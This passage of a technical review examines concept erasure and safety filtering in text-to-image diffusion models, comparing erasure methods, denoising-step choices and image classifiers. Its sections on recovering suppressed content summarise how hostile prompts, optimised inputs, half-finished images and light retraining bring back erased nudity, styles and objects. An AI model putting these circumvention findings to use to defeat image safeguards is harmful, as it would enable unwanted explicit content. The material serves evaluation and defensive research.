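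That fits the way ESD works, since its training target concerns only the prediction for the concept's prompt, so it teaches avoidance almost by definition. UCE is an even clearer case because it changes what the words contribute and leaves the rest of the network alone. The evidence for true removal is weaker. The three methods that showed signs of it, gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO, also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so a model's failure to draw a church, for example, could be a result of general damage. Lu and colleagues also found that STEREO and task vectors behaved differently from one test to another, so they don't treat the division between avoidance and removal as absolute. They did not test nudity or violence.

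### In what sense erasure acts early

Erasure acts at every denoising step, including the first. UCE and RECE change matrices that the network uses throughout the run, so the altered keys and values affect the image from the start. ESD trains on samples with varying amounts of noise, including some close to pure noise. None of the three methods has a warm-up like that of safe latent diffusion or concentrates on the early steps.

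Editing the weights leaves no separate module for a user to delete and adds no computation to each image. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured three sampling-time safeguards on SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only one to four steps. The safeguards added 14% to 126% to the generation time, while models with edited weights ran about as fast as the original.

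The abstract of the 2023 ESD paper concludes from this that the method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", although the introduction says only that circumvention is not easy. Later tests support the weaker statement at most, because erased content often returns under hostile inputs or further training. Xiahou and colleagues are more careful about their method. They aim to ensure that an attacker has to change the weights and can't just delete a module, and they do not hold the provider responsible for what happens after such a change.

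*SPARE* (Mola, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) puts the erasure in a small adapter, a set of extra weights that an operator can add or remove while the model is running. This is convenient for a closed service. In a public release, the erasure would be as easy to remove as safety guidance unless the developer merged the adapter into the model's weights and withheld the separate file.

### Training on only some of the steps

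If a concept takes shape during part of the run, a developer might train only on the steps in that part. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, tried this to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, run with 50 steps. They used ESD and their own method, KSCU, which has a similar objective but also varies the prompt's wording and trains the unprompted prediction.

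In the table, "nudity removed" is the share of 575 exposed body regions that a detector no longer found after the edit. The ASR is measured with hostile prompts that a program optimised to bring nudity back.

| Method | Steps trained | Nudity removed | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | All | 88.2% | 73.7% | 15.4 |
| ESD | First 70% | 90.4% | 57.7% | 69.7 |
| ESD | Last 70% | 85.9% | 80.9% | 15.2 |
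| KSCU | All | 96.0% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| KSCU | First 70% | 91.1% | 59.8% | 15.6 |
| KSCU | First 80% | 92.1% | 58.1% | 14.1 |
| KSCU | Last 70% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| KSCU | Last 60% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 15.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the ESD rows that training on early steps ruins the image's structure, and that erasure belongs in the later steps. An FID of 69.7 does mean badly damaged images. But their own method had an FID of only 15.6 when trained on the first 70% of steps, and it matched the best result in the table when trained on the first 80%. Early training therefore doesn't always ruin images, and something about combining it with ESD must have caused the damage.

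The ESD model whose images were ruined also had the lowest ASR of the three. This is weak evidence that early training makes erasure robust, because a model that generates poor images also generates poor images of nudity. Zhang and colleagues dismiss the very low ASRs of two rival methods for this reason.

With KSCU, the last 70% of steps did give the best balance. But the first 70% and the last 70% share the middle 40% of the run, so the comparison is between adding the first 30% and adding the last 30%. The sharpest change came from starting at 40% of the run instead of 30%, which cut the nudity removed from 96.5% to 79.7%. The important steps for nudity therefore seem to begin about a third of the way through, which is later than the first fifth that worked best for Safety-Guided Flow but still in the first half. Training also had to continue to the end. When it stopped short, the ASR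 rose to 89.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the last steps rebuilding what the earlier ones had suppressed.

The order of training seems to matter as well as the range of steps. KSCU repeatedly trains the steps in sequence, gradually moving the starting point later. Editing an early step changes the samples that reach later steps, so training an early step after a later one can make the later step's training obsolete. When steps were chosen at random, nudity removal fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Restricting ESD to the last 70% of steps weakened its erasure, but applying the full KSCU schedule to ESD raised nudity removal to 90.5% and lowered the ASR to 62.7%. The order probably matters more than the choice of late steps.

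### An argument from coarse and fine detail

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to train on later steps. They break an image down into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies are broad patterns of light and colour and high frequencies are fine detail. Broad patterns are much stronger in natural images, so they emerge from the noise sooner. If S(ω) is the strength of frequency ω and f(t) is a factor that grows as the noise shrinks, the ideal denoiser restores each frequency with the weight

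H = f(t)·S(ω) / (1 + f(t)·S(ω))

Suppose a broad pattern has a strength of 100 and a fine one a strength of 1. When f is 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.01, so the denoiser has restored half of the broad pattern and almost none of the fine one. When f reaches 1, the weights are 0.99 and 0.5.

The proof that coarse patterns come first is sound under its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues then argue that an unwanted concept consists of fine detail, so the model can't yet produce it in the early steps, and any attempt to erase it there must distort the broad structure instead. The proof does not establish this. A nude figure involves broad patterns such as pose, outline and large areas of skin colour. The proof also treats an image as a Gaussian random field, in which the different frequencies are independent. This is too simple to settle the matter, because such a field has no separate classes,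 and so no moment at which the image becomes one class rather than another.

One of their own experiments suggests the opposite. They generated pictures from a prompt for a naked woman and dropped the prompt partway. Even when they dropped it after 5 of 50 steps, the finished picture could still show explicit nudity, because the unprompted predictions continued to develop what was already in the sample. The experiment used only one prompt, but it suggests that whether a picture will contain nudity can be settled well before the fine detail appears. This result is also why KSCU trains the unprompted prediction, which ESD's target leaves out.

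### Other concepts, other steps

Mola and colleagues looked for the best steps to train by switching prompts during generation. After five steps with "green apple", changing the prompt to "red apple" no longer changed the colour. With "fox", they could switch to "dog" halfway through a 30-step run and still get a dog. These few examples suggest that training a model to replace one concept with another matters most at the steps where the two would produce different images. A fox and a dog have much the same broad shape, so they diverge late, while the colour of an apple covers a large area and is determined early. The best steps to train therefore depend on the substitute as well as the unwanted concept.

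Forgetting a single training image is a different task from erasing a concept. Park and Park favour the middle steps for it when there is no prompt. Their test partly explains this choice. They added noise to the image up to only a quarter or a half of the full scale, and checked whether the model could reconstruct it. The sampler never ran the first half of the usual process, so the test gives little evidence of how much those steps matter in a full run. For memorised prompts, they prefer the early steps because a prompt's influence on the predictions peaked before the classes separated.

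Xiahou and colleagues found that training on a single step can be enough to erase a concept. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's activations into many separate features, to find the features that respond to the concept. They reversed those features, then trained one cross-attention block to reproduce the corrected output. They trained on SDXL-Turbo's single step and also tested the edited model in four-step runs. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier still found the concept.

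| Concept | One step, original | One step, edited | Four steps, original | Four steps, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 93% | 6% | 88% | 2% |
| Van Gogh's style | 42% | 4% | 92% | 38% |
| Church | 98% | 16% | 99% | 30% |
| Parachute | 98% | 54% | 98% | 54% |

In example pictures, the effect lasted in runs of up to 30 steps. Xiahou and colleagues take this as evidence that a few early steps are sufficient, since those steps set the layout. The result for nudity is impressive, but SDXL-Turbo can produce a complete image in its first step, while an ordinary model needs the whole run. Training on that step therefore isn't the same as training on the first of 50. For the ordinary versions of Stable Diffusion, the researchers collected training data from across the run. The edit also carried over less well for Van Gogh's style than for nudity, which fits the earlier finding that style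 settles later than layout.

ESD barely worked on SDXL-Turbo. With one step, about 83% of images still showed the erased concept, compared with 82% for the original model. Xiahou and colleagues attribute this to the small number of steps available for the intervention. The absence of classifier-free guidance may be another reason. In the example with one element, guidance turned a change from 0.15 to 0.05 into a much larger one, and a model that runs without guidance would not amplify the edit this way.

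### How much the studies really disagree

A good period for training is not necessarily a good period for guidance, because the network uses the same weights throughout the run. An edit learned at one noise level also changes the predictions at others, so training on a single step can affect a longer run, and training on early steps could damage details that form much later.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Recognising one training image depends on details that appear after the class has settled, so it makes sense to work at later steps than for a memorised prompt. Zhang and colleagues also vary the range by task. They use the last 70% of steps for objects and nudity, the last 50% for styles and, according to their appendix, only the last 20% for particular people and landmarks. That order is plausible, but they compared different ranges only for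 nudity. Their main text also gives the 70% range for everything except styles, so the figure for people and landmarks is uncertain.

The two results on nudity still conflict somewhat, because one method starts a third of the way through the run and the other relies on the first step. The methods train very different models in different ways, and neither result isolates the early steps of an ordinary run. Moving a short window of fixed length through the run, as in the tests of Safety-Guided Flow, would be a better test. Until someone runs that test with a method that doesn't damage the images, a developer who wants to erase nudity has little reason to leave out the early steps except to save computing time or protect image quality.

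## Attempts to recover suppressed content

Researchers have tried to recover suppressed content using hostile prompts, inputs computed for one model, half-finished images, and further training. A safeguard that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

### Hostile prompts collected in advance

*Decoupled Safety Control* compares steering and erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the three sets of nudity prompts also used to test Safety-Guided Flow. In the table, "early guidance" means Safety-Guided Flow, and "add-on" means the method that *Decoupled Safety Control* proposes. The middle columns give ASR.

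| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| Safe latent diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 |
| Safe latent diffusion and early guidance | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 36.83 |
| SAFREE and early guidance | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 23.73 |
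| SAFREE and the add-on | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 |

Safe latent diffusion does little against the MMA-Diffusion prompts, as expected of a method designed to prevent accidental nudity. RECE, the best single safeguard on Ring-A-Bell, fails on about two-thirds of the MMA-Diffusion prompts. SAFREE with early guidance beats RECE on all three collections and has a better FID, although this compares two combined safeguards with a single one.

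These results favour early steering over erasure only against fixed lists of prompts. An attacker who knew that the guidance relied on a fixed set of unsafe images, or stopped partway through the run, could look for prompts that exploited either fact, which might make the ASR much higher.

Even on fixed prompts, the ranking of defences differs between studies. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven defences on the same model. On its version of Ring-A-Bell, ESD had an ASR of 26% and SAFREE 77%. *Decoupled Safety Control* reports the reverse order, with ESD at 46% and SAFREE at 28%. The undefended model's ASR was 98% in one study and 80% in the other, so the two tests also differed in difficulty.

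The measured success rate also depends on the detector. Farashah and colleagues generated images with FLUX.1 [dev] from the MMA-Diffusion prompts and ran two classifiers on them. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, flagged 68% of the images from the undefended model, while LlavaGuard, which classifies the image as a whole, rated only 12% as sexually unsafe. For Ring-A-Bell after erasure, the figures were 48% with NudeNet and 16% with LlavaGuard. The researchers inspected some of the images that NudeNet flagged after erasure and found clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. An ASR from NudeNet alone may therefore overstate how often an attack on a newer model succeeds.

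### Inputs computed for one model

A harder test gives the attacker access to the erased model and lets a program search for inputs that bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues did this for the ten objects and three artists' styles in their audit. One search produced adversarial text, and the other produced a numerical encoding, which need not match anything a person could type. A third test added extra noise during sampling, without any search. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept.

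| Method | Optimised encoding | Optimised text | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 21.0% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 16.6% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |

After UCE, the concept appeared in only 4.4% of images generated from ordinary prompts. An optimised encoding raised this to 71%, close to the original model's 78% when prompted directly for the concept.

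One objection is that the search may add the concept itself rather than recover it from the model. An encoding fitted to pictures of churches contains some information about churches, so a church in the output doesn't prove that the model retained the concept. The same search failed almost completely on models trained with gradient ascent, which suggests that the encoding alone isn't enough to produce the concept. But those models were badly damaged, so this result only partly answers the objection.

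The extra-noise test avoids the problem because it gives the model no information about the concept. Its figures are higher because they count the best of several attempts. But even with ordinary samplers that add fresh noise at each step, the concept returned in 13% to 21% of images from the ESD and UCE models. Someone who tests an erased model with a single deterministic sampler could miss this.

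The text column is more relevant to a closed service, because users can type words but normally can't submit encodings. RECE looks much better by that measure, with 7% instead of 58%. However, the program that searched for the text had access to the model's internals, which users of a service do not have.

Farashah and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and optimised inputs when they erased ten celebrities at once. With GLoCE, which adds a small module to the network for each erased person, 5% of images were still recognisable on ordinary prompts, and 38% were when an attack used the model's internals. ESD and UCE reached 92% and 76% under the same attack. Three methods that change the text encoder instead of the image network stayed between 4% and 6%, though the test had only 50 images per method.

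### Finishing a picture that another model started

The most informative experiment about early steps split generation between two models. Lu and colleagues used the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps in generating a concept, then had a model from which they had erased that concept finish the image. The table shows how often a classifier found the concept in the finished image.

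| Model that finishes the picture | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

A tenth of the run raised UCE's rate from 4% to 43%, more than half the original model's rate. A fifth of the run raised it to about four-fifths of the original rate. UCE's altered weights were in use for the remaining 40 or 45 steps, but they usually could not turn the picture into something else. So although the edit covers every step, much of its protection comes from the first few, when the prompt would otherwise have steered the picture toward the concept.

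The results also show that the content is not completely fixed after five steps, since the UCE model's completion rate was 19 percentage points higher from a 10-step start than from a 5-step start. How firmly the start fixes the content also depends on the model that takes over, because a model trained to avoid a concept can change features that an ordinary model would keep. STEREO almost always turned a 5-step start into something else. From a 10-step start, the concept survived in about a quarter as many pictures with STEREO as with the original model.

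General damage to the model may explain much of gradient ascent's 3%. It doesn't fully explain the results for STEREO, which did about as badly as gradient ascent on unrelated concepts but finished over six times as many of the 10-step starts. STEREO evidently left the model with some ability to generate the content it was meant to remove, and optimised inputs had mostly failed to reveal that ability.

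The relay starts unguarded and finishes guarded, so it bears most directly on safeguards that begin late. A safeguard that misses the first tenth of the run may have to change a picture that is already partly determined. This makes a long warm-up risky for content that depends on the picture's overall shape. A safeguard with a warm-up can still work in some cases. Safe latent diffusion, for example, actively pushes against unsafe content and is able to clothe a figure after 10 steps.

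The relay reverses the arrangement of a safeguard that acts only at the start. Testing such a safeguard directly would mean passing a guarded start to an unguarded model. The relay nevertheless shows that the safeguard depends on catching unsafe starts, because later steps tend to develop whatever they receive and are unlikely to stop anything that gets through. Xiahou and colleagues could erase concepts by training on a single early step, and early guidance worked well on hostile prompts, but in both cases every picture passed through the guarded steps.

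Many editing tools add some noise to a picture that the user uploads, then run only the later part of the denoising process. A safeguard confined to the first fifth of the run might therefore never operate. A service that accepts uploaded images needs some protection in the later steps or on the finished output, even if its early guidance works well on text prompts.

In a related test, Lu and colleagues hid part of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, compared with 78% for the original model. These figures exaggerate the failure of erasure, because the classifier also saw the visible part of the original picture. The examples are more informative. The task-vector model, which had held up well against optimised encodings, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

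The relay is useful as a diagnostic, and it suggests that UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD teach a model to avoid a concept more than they remove it. It makes little sense as an attack, since anyone who has the original model can let it finish the picture.

### The cost of resisting recovery

In the audit by Lu and colleagues, the methods that best resisted recovery also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Under an optimised encoding, the erased concept reappeared in 71% of images from UCE models and 6% from STEREO models. But the STEREO models produced recognisable images of unrelated concepts only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for UCE.

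The trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unrelated concepts varies by method. The recovery rate was 32% for ESD-u and 66% for ESD-x, yet ESD-u's accuracy on unrelated concepts was only one point lower. Some of the damage to those concepts therefore comes from how a method works rather than from robustness itself.

Farashah and colleagues found the same tension with nudity. They averaged the ASR over three collections of hostile prompts and measured image quality with everyday captions. They give no FID for the original model, so their FID probably measures distance from that model's images.

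| Method | Average ASR | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | – | 31.45 |
| SPM | 82.8% | 5.52 | 31.36 |
| SAFREE | 55.6% | 11.00 | 31.15 |
| UCE | 43.4% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | 4.0% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| TEA | 1.1% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

Every method with a lower FID than TEA left an average ASR above 30%. Their FIDs were between 5 and 12, except for one version of safe latent diffusion at 13.47. TEA trains the text encoder until a second network can no longer tell prompts for nudity from harmless ones. AdvUnlearn also changes the text encoder, by training it against hostile prompts. This training took about 15 hours, compared with 5 seconds for TEA, and gave a slightly higher ASR and a clearly lower CLIP score. Better methods can evidently achieve robustness with less training time and a smaller loss in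 CLIP score, at least on Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA left an ASR of 7.5%, while the two alternatives left about 25% but had better image quality.

The most direct evidence of a trade-off comes from changing the setting in TEA that determines how strongly training protects the encodings of harmless prompts. When Farashah and colleagues quadrupled it, the CLIP score rose from 30.34 to 30.97, but the average ASR rose from 1.3% to 5.0%. Training only on the words that named the concept also did less damage to harmless images, but it raised the ASR on MMA-Diffusion from 1% to 28%. Because a text encoder spreads the meaning of each word over the rest of the prompt, the untouched words still carried the idea of nudity to the image network.

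Averages over everyday captions can miss damage to related concepts. With ten celebrities erased, TEA's images of 100 other celebrities were recognisable 83% of the time, down from 90% for the original model. Low recognition of the erased celebrities can also be misleading. The detector found a face in only 66% to 74% of ESD's pictures of them, so part of ESD's apparent success came from pictures with no detectable face.

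### Bringing a concept back by retraining

Someone who can change a model's weights does not need a carefully worded prompt to recover suppressed content. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then gave each resulting model a small amount of further training to bring the object back. They tried two kinds of training and checked the results with a classifier.

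| Erased with | Before retraining | First kind of retraining | Second kind of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The original model scored 74.9%, so ESD's erasure disappeared completely in one case. Each run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang timed the runs on cassette players, which the original model drew recognisably only 7% of the time, so the timing shows how quickly the training runs but not how quickly a model regains a concept it once drew well. Artistic styles returned too, but some of their similarity scores are over four times the original model's, so the style results are harder to trust than the object results.

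*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that light retraining on pictures in Van Gogh's style undid most of the erasures tested. For ESD, UCE and two other methods, the share of pictures without the style fell to between 1.5% and 18.5%. For the paper's own method, it fell from 99% to zero. The paper notes that reversibility could be useful if the reason for an erasure no longer applies.

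AdvUnlearn was the exception and kept 72.5%, probably because its protection is in the text encoder and the retraining changed only the image network. The result may therefore reflect where the retraining took place more than how deeply AdvUnlearn had removed the style.

Recovery through further training is ambiguous in the same way as recovery through optimised encodings. Training on pictures of a concept could teach the model that concept again from scratch, so a quick return doesn't prove that the model had kept it. The evidence is stronger when the concept comes back after training on something else.

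### When harmless training undoes an erasure

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts with seven methods, then trained the models further on similar images that were not chosen to restore the erased concepts. After erasing 100 celebrities, for example, they trained on pictures of different celebrities. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier found the erased content before and after this further training.

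| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

The new pictures contained none of the erased celebrities, so the models must have kept most of what they needed to draw them. Some models even produced erased objects that the prompt did not mention. For example, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car, one of the erased objects.

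UCE was by far the most stable method, although its steady result for unsafe content means little because the erasure had barely worked. UCE links a name to a more general term, and ordinary training on other subjects does little to undo that link. Liu and Zhang found that deliberate retraining does undo it, and optimised inputs and half-finished images get around it. UCE is therefore among the weakest methods against deliberate attempts to recover content, even though it best withstands accidental damage.

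Suriyakumar and colleagues also ask which denoising steps contribute most to the return. They analyse a simplified model whose noise prediction is a matrix W multiplied by the noisy sample, and in which erasure has removed W's effect along the directions that carry the concept. With α_t and σ_t as the shares of image and noise, further training pushes W back into those directions with a gradient of at least

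2 · σ_t · √γ

and changes W there by at least

2 · σ_t · √γ / (α_t² · λ + σ_t²)

Here γ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those of the new training data, and λ is the largest variance of the new data within the erased directions.

The gradient is largest at early steps, but the change in the weights need not be. With λ = 0.1, the bound on the gradient is about three times as large at an early step (σ_t² = 0.99) as at a late step (σ_t² = 0.1), but the bound on the change in the weights is about 1.7 times as large at the late step. The theory therefore does not show that the early steps are the ones to protect.

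It also overstates the importance of overlap. In this simplified model, the gradient along each erased direction is exactly 2σ_t whatever the new pictures show, because the network is trained to predict noise in every direction. That helps explain why harmless training can undo an erasure, but not why it undoes the erasure much more with some methods than with others.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to keep erased concepts from returning when a model is trained further. Without their method, golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after training on just 50 images of other subjects, though this training began with the most closely related material. Van Gogh's style took longer to return, and it did not return at all when it had been erased with ESD-x or UCE.

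Aladawi and colleagues train the erased model a little further while avoiding changes along directions associated with visually similar things, such as pearls and table-tennis balls when the erased concept is golf balls. With this method, golf balls returned at the fourth checkpoint instead of the first. The researchers report complete protection for Van Gogh's style, but the classifier still recognised the style in up to 28.6% of images, just under their threshold of 30%. Their claim that later training "cannot undo the achieved erasure" is too strong, because golf balls still returned.

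### What changes when an attacker has the weights

Many robustness claims do not cover attackers who change the model's weights. Farashah and colleagues, for example, consider people who can read the weights to compute a hostile input, but not people who edit them. That limit is reasonable for a closed service but not for a public model, where an edit confined to the text encoder is especially easy to undo. Because the encoder is a separate part, Farashah and colleagues could move their edited encoders from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to FLUX.1 [dev] without any training. Someone with the model files could just as easily put an unedited encoder back.

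*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that models from which a concept had been erased relearned it after malicious training, even when they were built to resist hostile prompts. Its proposed defence prepares the model so that an attempt to relearn the concept also destroys related harmless knowledge. According to Aladawi and colleagues, this defence takes about two hours on high-end hardware, compared with six minutes for their own method, and can't distinguish malicious training from legitimate training.

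If no defence stops retraining, the useful measure of a defence is how much effort retraining takes. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) scores erased models by how slowly they relearn harmful content. A delay offers some protection against casual misuse, but the runs by Liu and Zhang suggest that it can last only minutes for ESD and UCE.

Erasure protects a public release only if the erasure survives retraining and the developer never released the unedited model. Nearly all of these experiments erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose unedited weights are already public, so nobody needs to attack an erased copy to get the missing content.

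A company that keeps its weights private can still undo an erasure by accident if it updates the model or lets customers train it on their own pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the original developer or the person who did the later training is responsible when erased content returns. In either case, a test done before the later training is weak evidence about the model that people end up using, so whoever does that training needs to repeat it.

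## Checking unfinished images and filtering finished ones

Further training can bring an erased concept back, but it doesn't weaken an output filter, which works the same way whatever the source of the unsafe content. The filter can catch nudity that a user requested in disguised language, that the model added unasked, or that was already in an uploaded picture.

An operator can update the filter without changing the generator, and can use it with several generators. The filter also does not alter the pictures it passes. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the Safety Checker, the standard output filter for Stable Diffusion, on two collections of everyday captions. It blocked 0.6% of the pictures from the first and 2.3% from the second. On the first collection, the CLIP score was 28.4 with no safeguard and 28.3 with the filter, even counting the black images that replaced blocked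 pictures. Safe latent diffusion lowered the score to 26.3 at the medium setting and 27.3 at the maximum.

The filter also has drawbacks. Anyone running public code can delete it. It blocks an unsafe image instead of repairing it, so a person who wrote a careless prompt gets a black square. By the time it acts, the operator has paid for the whole run and the unsafe image exists on the operator's computers, which matters most for material that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children. Filters also make mistakes, and their error rates vary widely.

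### How often image classifiers are wrong

In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Safety Checker matched their labels on 59.0% of the images, an older research classifier on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%. Many studies of image safeguards use the Safety Checker to represent output filters, so they probably underestimate what a good filter can do.

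Accuracy also varies with the kind of harm. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images. They scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged images that are truly unsafe) and recall R (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The best model, GPT-4V, still missed some hateful symbols, such as neo-Nazi tattoos. Classifiers trained only on real photographs, including NudeNet, did worse on AI-generated images, partly because those images often show unsafe content in an artistic style or consist of several pictures in a grid.

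Those models are now old, and newer general-purpose models do much better. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which mixes images with other media, the best model scored 91.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines catching harmful content with leaving harmless content alone. One small model did fairly well on safety, scoring 80.3, but scored only 32.3 on the combined measure because it flagged so much harmless material, so a filter's catch rate is of little use without its false positive rate.

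Filtering is difficult partly because people disagree about what is unsafe. The three people who labelled the images for Qu and colleagues reached only moderate agreement. Different services also need different rules, since a medical site may allow nudity that a children's site must block. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a filter can follow whichever written policy it receives. They paired 265 images with 28 policies, choosing combinations so that nearly every image was acceptable under some policies but not others.

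| Filter | Correct decisions | Score for changing the decision when the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | – |

About half of the correct answers were "block", so the two specialised filters at the top of the table did little better than guessing. They seem to apply the idea of harm they learned in training and make little use of the policy. All the cases were deliberately borderline, so these filters would do better on ordinary traffic.

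PolicyShiftGuard, the filter that Song and colleagues trained for this task, decides in about 0.16 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for Gemini. Its accuracy falls from 86% on the kinds of policy it trained on to 70% on new ones, where Gemini reaches 78%. An operator can change a filter's rules by editing text, which is far easier than erasing another concept from a generator, but should check that the filter follows the new rules.

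### Detectors that act before the picture is finished

An in-generation detector checks for unsafe content during denoising so that the operator can stop the run early. FlowGuard, from *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), reconstructs a rough picture from the unfinished latent and classifies it. CSTI, from *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reads activations that classifier-free guidance already produces. T2S2, from *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (Sakurai, Yan and Xu, 2026), checks intermediate estimates of the clean image. If it finds unsafe content, it adjusts the prompt's encoding and restarts from the same noise instead of ending generation.

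| | FlowGuard | CSTI | T2S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Step 20 of 50 | Steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, with one decision after step 15 | Every step until it finds something, up to step 10 of 28 |
| Main result | F1 of 0.86–0.90 on generators used in training, 0.74–0.88 on others | Catches 92–96% of unsafe prompts while stopping 5% of harmless ones | Nudity in 5% of pictures from a hostile prompt set, down from 73% |
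| What the result is judged against | People's labels of the finished pictures | Whether the prompt came from an unsafe collection | NudeNet's verdict on the finished pictures, after any repair |
| Effect on cost | Skips 60% of the steps when it stops a run | Saves 61–72% of the time when it stops a run | Up to 7.1 seconds for hostile prompts, about 1.9 for harmless ones |

Only FlowGuard's result measures how well a detector predicts the finished picture. The figures for CSTI and T2S2 measure different things, so readers can't use the table to rank the three.

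### What FlowGuard can see at step 20

FlowGuard replaces the generator's decoder with a much simpler linear one:

x̂ = W·z_t + b

Here z_t is the unfinished latent, and W and b are numbers fitted separately for each generator. About 100 pairs of latents and images are enough to fit them, and the decoder then produces a recognisable picture 128 pixels across. FlowGuard decodes the noisy latent rather than the clean estimate, so it blurs the picture to suppress some of the noise. The same classifier checks pictures from every generator, so supporting a new generator requires only a new linear decoder and no new safety labels.

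The classifier trained first on nearly finished pictures and then on increasingly noisy ones. This gradual approach made a large difference. A version trained at a single noise level peaked at an F1 of only 0.78, around steps 20 to 25, and fell to 0.67 by step 49.

Yang and colleagues tested FlowGuard on nine generators, including four that were not used to train the classifier. It did clearly worse on two of those four, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, catching only about 65% of the unsafe pictures from each. If a service used FlowGuard instead of an output filter on these two models, about a third of the unsafe pictures would get through.

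FlowGuard beat existing image classifiers by a wide margin, but the comparison used noisy pictures from step 20, which those classifiers were not built to handle. It therefore doesn't show that FlowGuard is better than a filter on the finished picture. FlowGuard's own results at different steps are more useful, because they show that the same classifier is considerably less accurate when it checks early. Its F1 rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the end of the run, compared with an average of 0.85 at step 20.

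The linear decoder cut the time needed to decode an unfinished picture from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and peak memory by over 97%, but these figures don't measure the time saved by stopping a run. The 8.1 seconds is also unusually long, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 2.4 seconds to generate a whole picture on a consumer graphics card in CSTI's tests. An ordinary output filter needs no extra decoding, because the service has to decode the finished picture anyway.

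### What CSTI reads from guidance

CSTI takes one layer's activations from the prompted and unprompted halves of classifier-free guidance and subtracts them:

D_t = H_t(prompt) − H_t(no prompt)

For each channel of this difference, it records the average and the root mean square, which measures the typical size regardless of sign. It feeds the combined values from steps 5, 10 and 15 to logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each detector covers one concept on one generator and trains on 144 examples of the concept and 256 harmless ones, with no hostile prompts. Its good results on hostile prompts are therefore more convincing than if it had trained on similar attacks.

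CSTI did better across five generators than an earlier detector from *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025). That detector classifies the noise prediction and caught 76% to 91% of the same unsafe prompts. Using only step 5, very early in generation, CSTI caught 88% of the nudity prompts and 85% of the violence prompts.

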